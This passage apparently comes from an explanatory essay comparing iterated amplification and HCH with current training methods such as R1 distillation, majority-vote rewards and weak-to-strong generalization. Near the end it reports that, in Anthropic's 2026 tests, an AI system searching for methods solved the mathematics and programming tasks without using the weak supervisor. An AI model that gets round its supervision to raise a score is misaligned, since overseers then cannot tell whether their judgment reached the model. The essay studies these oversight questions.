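- Differences between people were hard to separate from noise. The researchers couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were all equally accurate.
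- There were fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, too few for an algorithm to learn which kinds of question people find hard.

One of the best algorithms relied only on how everyone's answers to the same question changed over time, ignoring the question's wording and the person's identity. Such an algorithm can't predict answers to a question that no human has answered, which A₀ would have to do constantly. It also can't distinguish Hugh from anyone else.

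The study still includes one useful comparison, with an imaginary predictor that has the true answers and predicts that everyone will report them with complete confidence. Its errors were 0.216 and 0.242, much worse than always predicting 50%. A model can therefore be more accurate than a person about a subject and still be very bad at predicting what that person will conclude. HCH requires predicting the person's conclusions, but tests with an answer key usually measure accuracy about the subject.

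The researchers suggested that future experiments use questions without objective answers, such as how useful a research paper is to a particular reader. They had tried this with machine learning papers, but too few volunteers took part. That task would have been closer to the kind of judgment HCH is meant to capture.

### Who decides that an answer is better

Developers now routinely train language models on answers that took a model a long time to produce. An early, openly described example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. During training, the model made many long attempts at mathematics and programming problems. A program rewarded attempts whose final answer matched the answer key or whose code passed tests. DeepSeek then collected about 600,000 successful solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, and trained smaller models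 on all of them.

Extended thinking produces better answers and another model learns to give them, which follows the outline of amplification and distillation. But each attempt is one long run rather than a tree. A model can produce examples of long thought in minutes, which removes Christiano's practical reason for the time limit, though the examples then no longer come from a person.

The larger difference is in how each method determines which answer is better. Christiano and colleagues explain that iterated amplification uses no outside measure of success. The goal is implicit in how the person splits questions and combines the replies, which usually involves judgments of value as well as fact. R1's mathematical training measured success against an answer key. People had written the problems, and DeepSeek used models of human preferences for more general requests, but nobody had to judge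 the reasoning in each successful proof or program.

Other methods from 2025 don't use an answer key. They reward whichever answer most of the model's own attempts agree on, so they also reward mistakes that most attempts share.

| Training | What produces the better answer | What decides that it is better |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification, as proposed | A person with many calls to the model | The person's way of splitting and combining |
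| The 2018 puzzles | A program with many calls to the model | The program's fixed rules |
| OpenAI's book summaries | A model that summarizes summaries | People who write and compare summaries |
| R1 on mathematics and code | Long attempts by the model | Answer keys and tests |
| Training on majority answers | Many attempts by the model | Agreement among the attempts |

OpenAI's book-summarization work is the closest of these to the original proposal, because people provided the training signal at every level. Even there, a fixed program divided the books into sections.

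One hope is that a model trained mostly on mathematics could apply its new ability to questions of value with a little human guidance. Researchers study a version of this by letting a weak model stand in for the human. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a strong model learns from labels written by a weaker model. It may copy the weak model's errors, or it may already have learned enough about the task to do it as intended. *EnsemW2S* (2024) improves the supervision by combining several weak models, trained only on human-level examples, into one better teacher. The strong student then did significantly better on both familiar and new kinds of questions.

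For HCH, a model that does better than its teacher has not necessarily succeeded. Hugh would want the model to correct his arithmetic mistakes, but if it "corrects" how much he cares about strangers, it has replaced his judgment with something else. Both changes raise the model's accuracy score whenever the answer key agrees with the model.

Anthropic ran into a related problem in 2026 in weak-to-strong tests that covered mathematics, programming, and predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. Five hand-tuned methods mostly closed only about a fifth of the gap between the weak supervisor and what the strong model could do. An AI system searching for better methods then found various ways to solve the mathematics and programming tasks without the weak supervisor, so Anthropic relied on the chat preferences while developing methods. A high score in mathematics or programming may be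 no evidence that a supervisor's judgment has reached the model, because the model may not have needed it.

This leaves human preferences as the part of present training that most resembles Hugh's contribution. But people usually compare chat replies in minutes, so they mostly supply what Evans and colleagues call fast judgments. In the researchers' example, a student looks for lectures on a video site that learns from clicks and likes. The site recommends a lecture that looks useful, but another student who spent hours checking the sources would have found it was full of mistakes.
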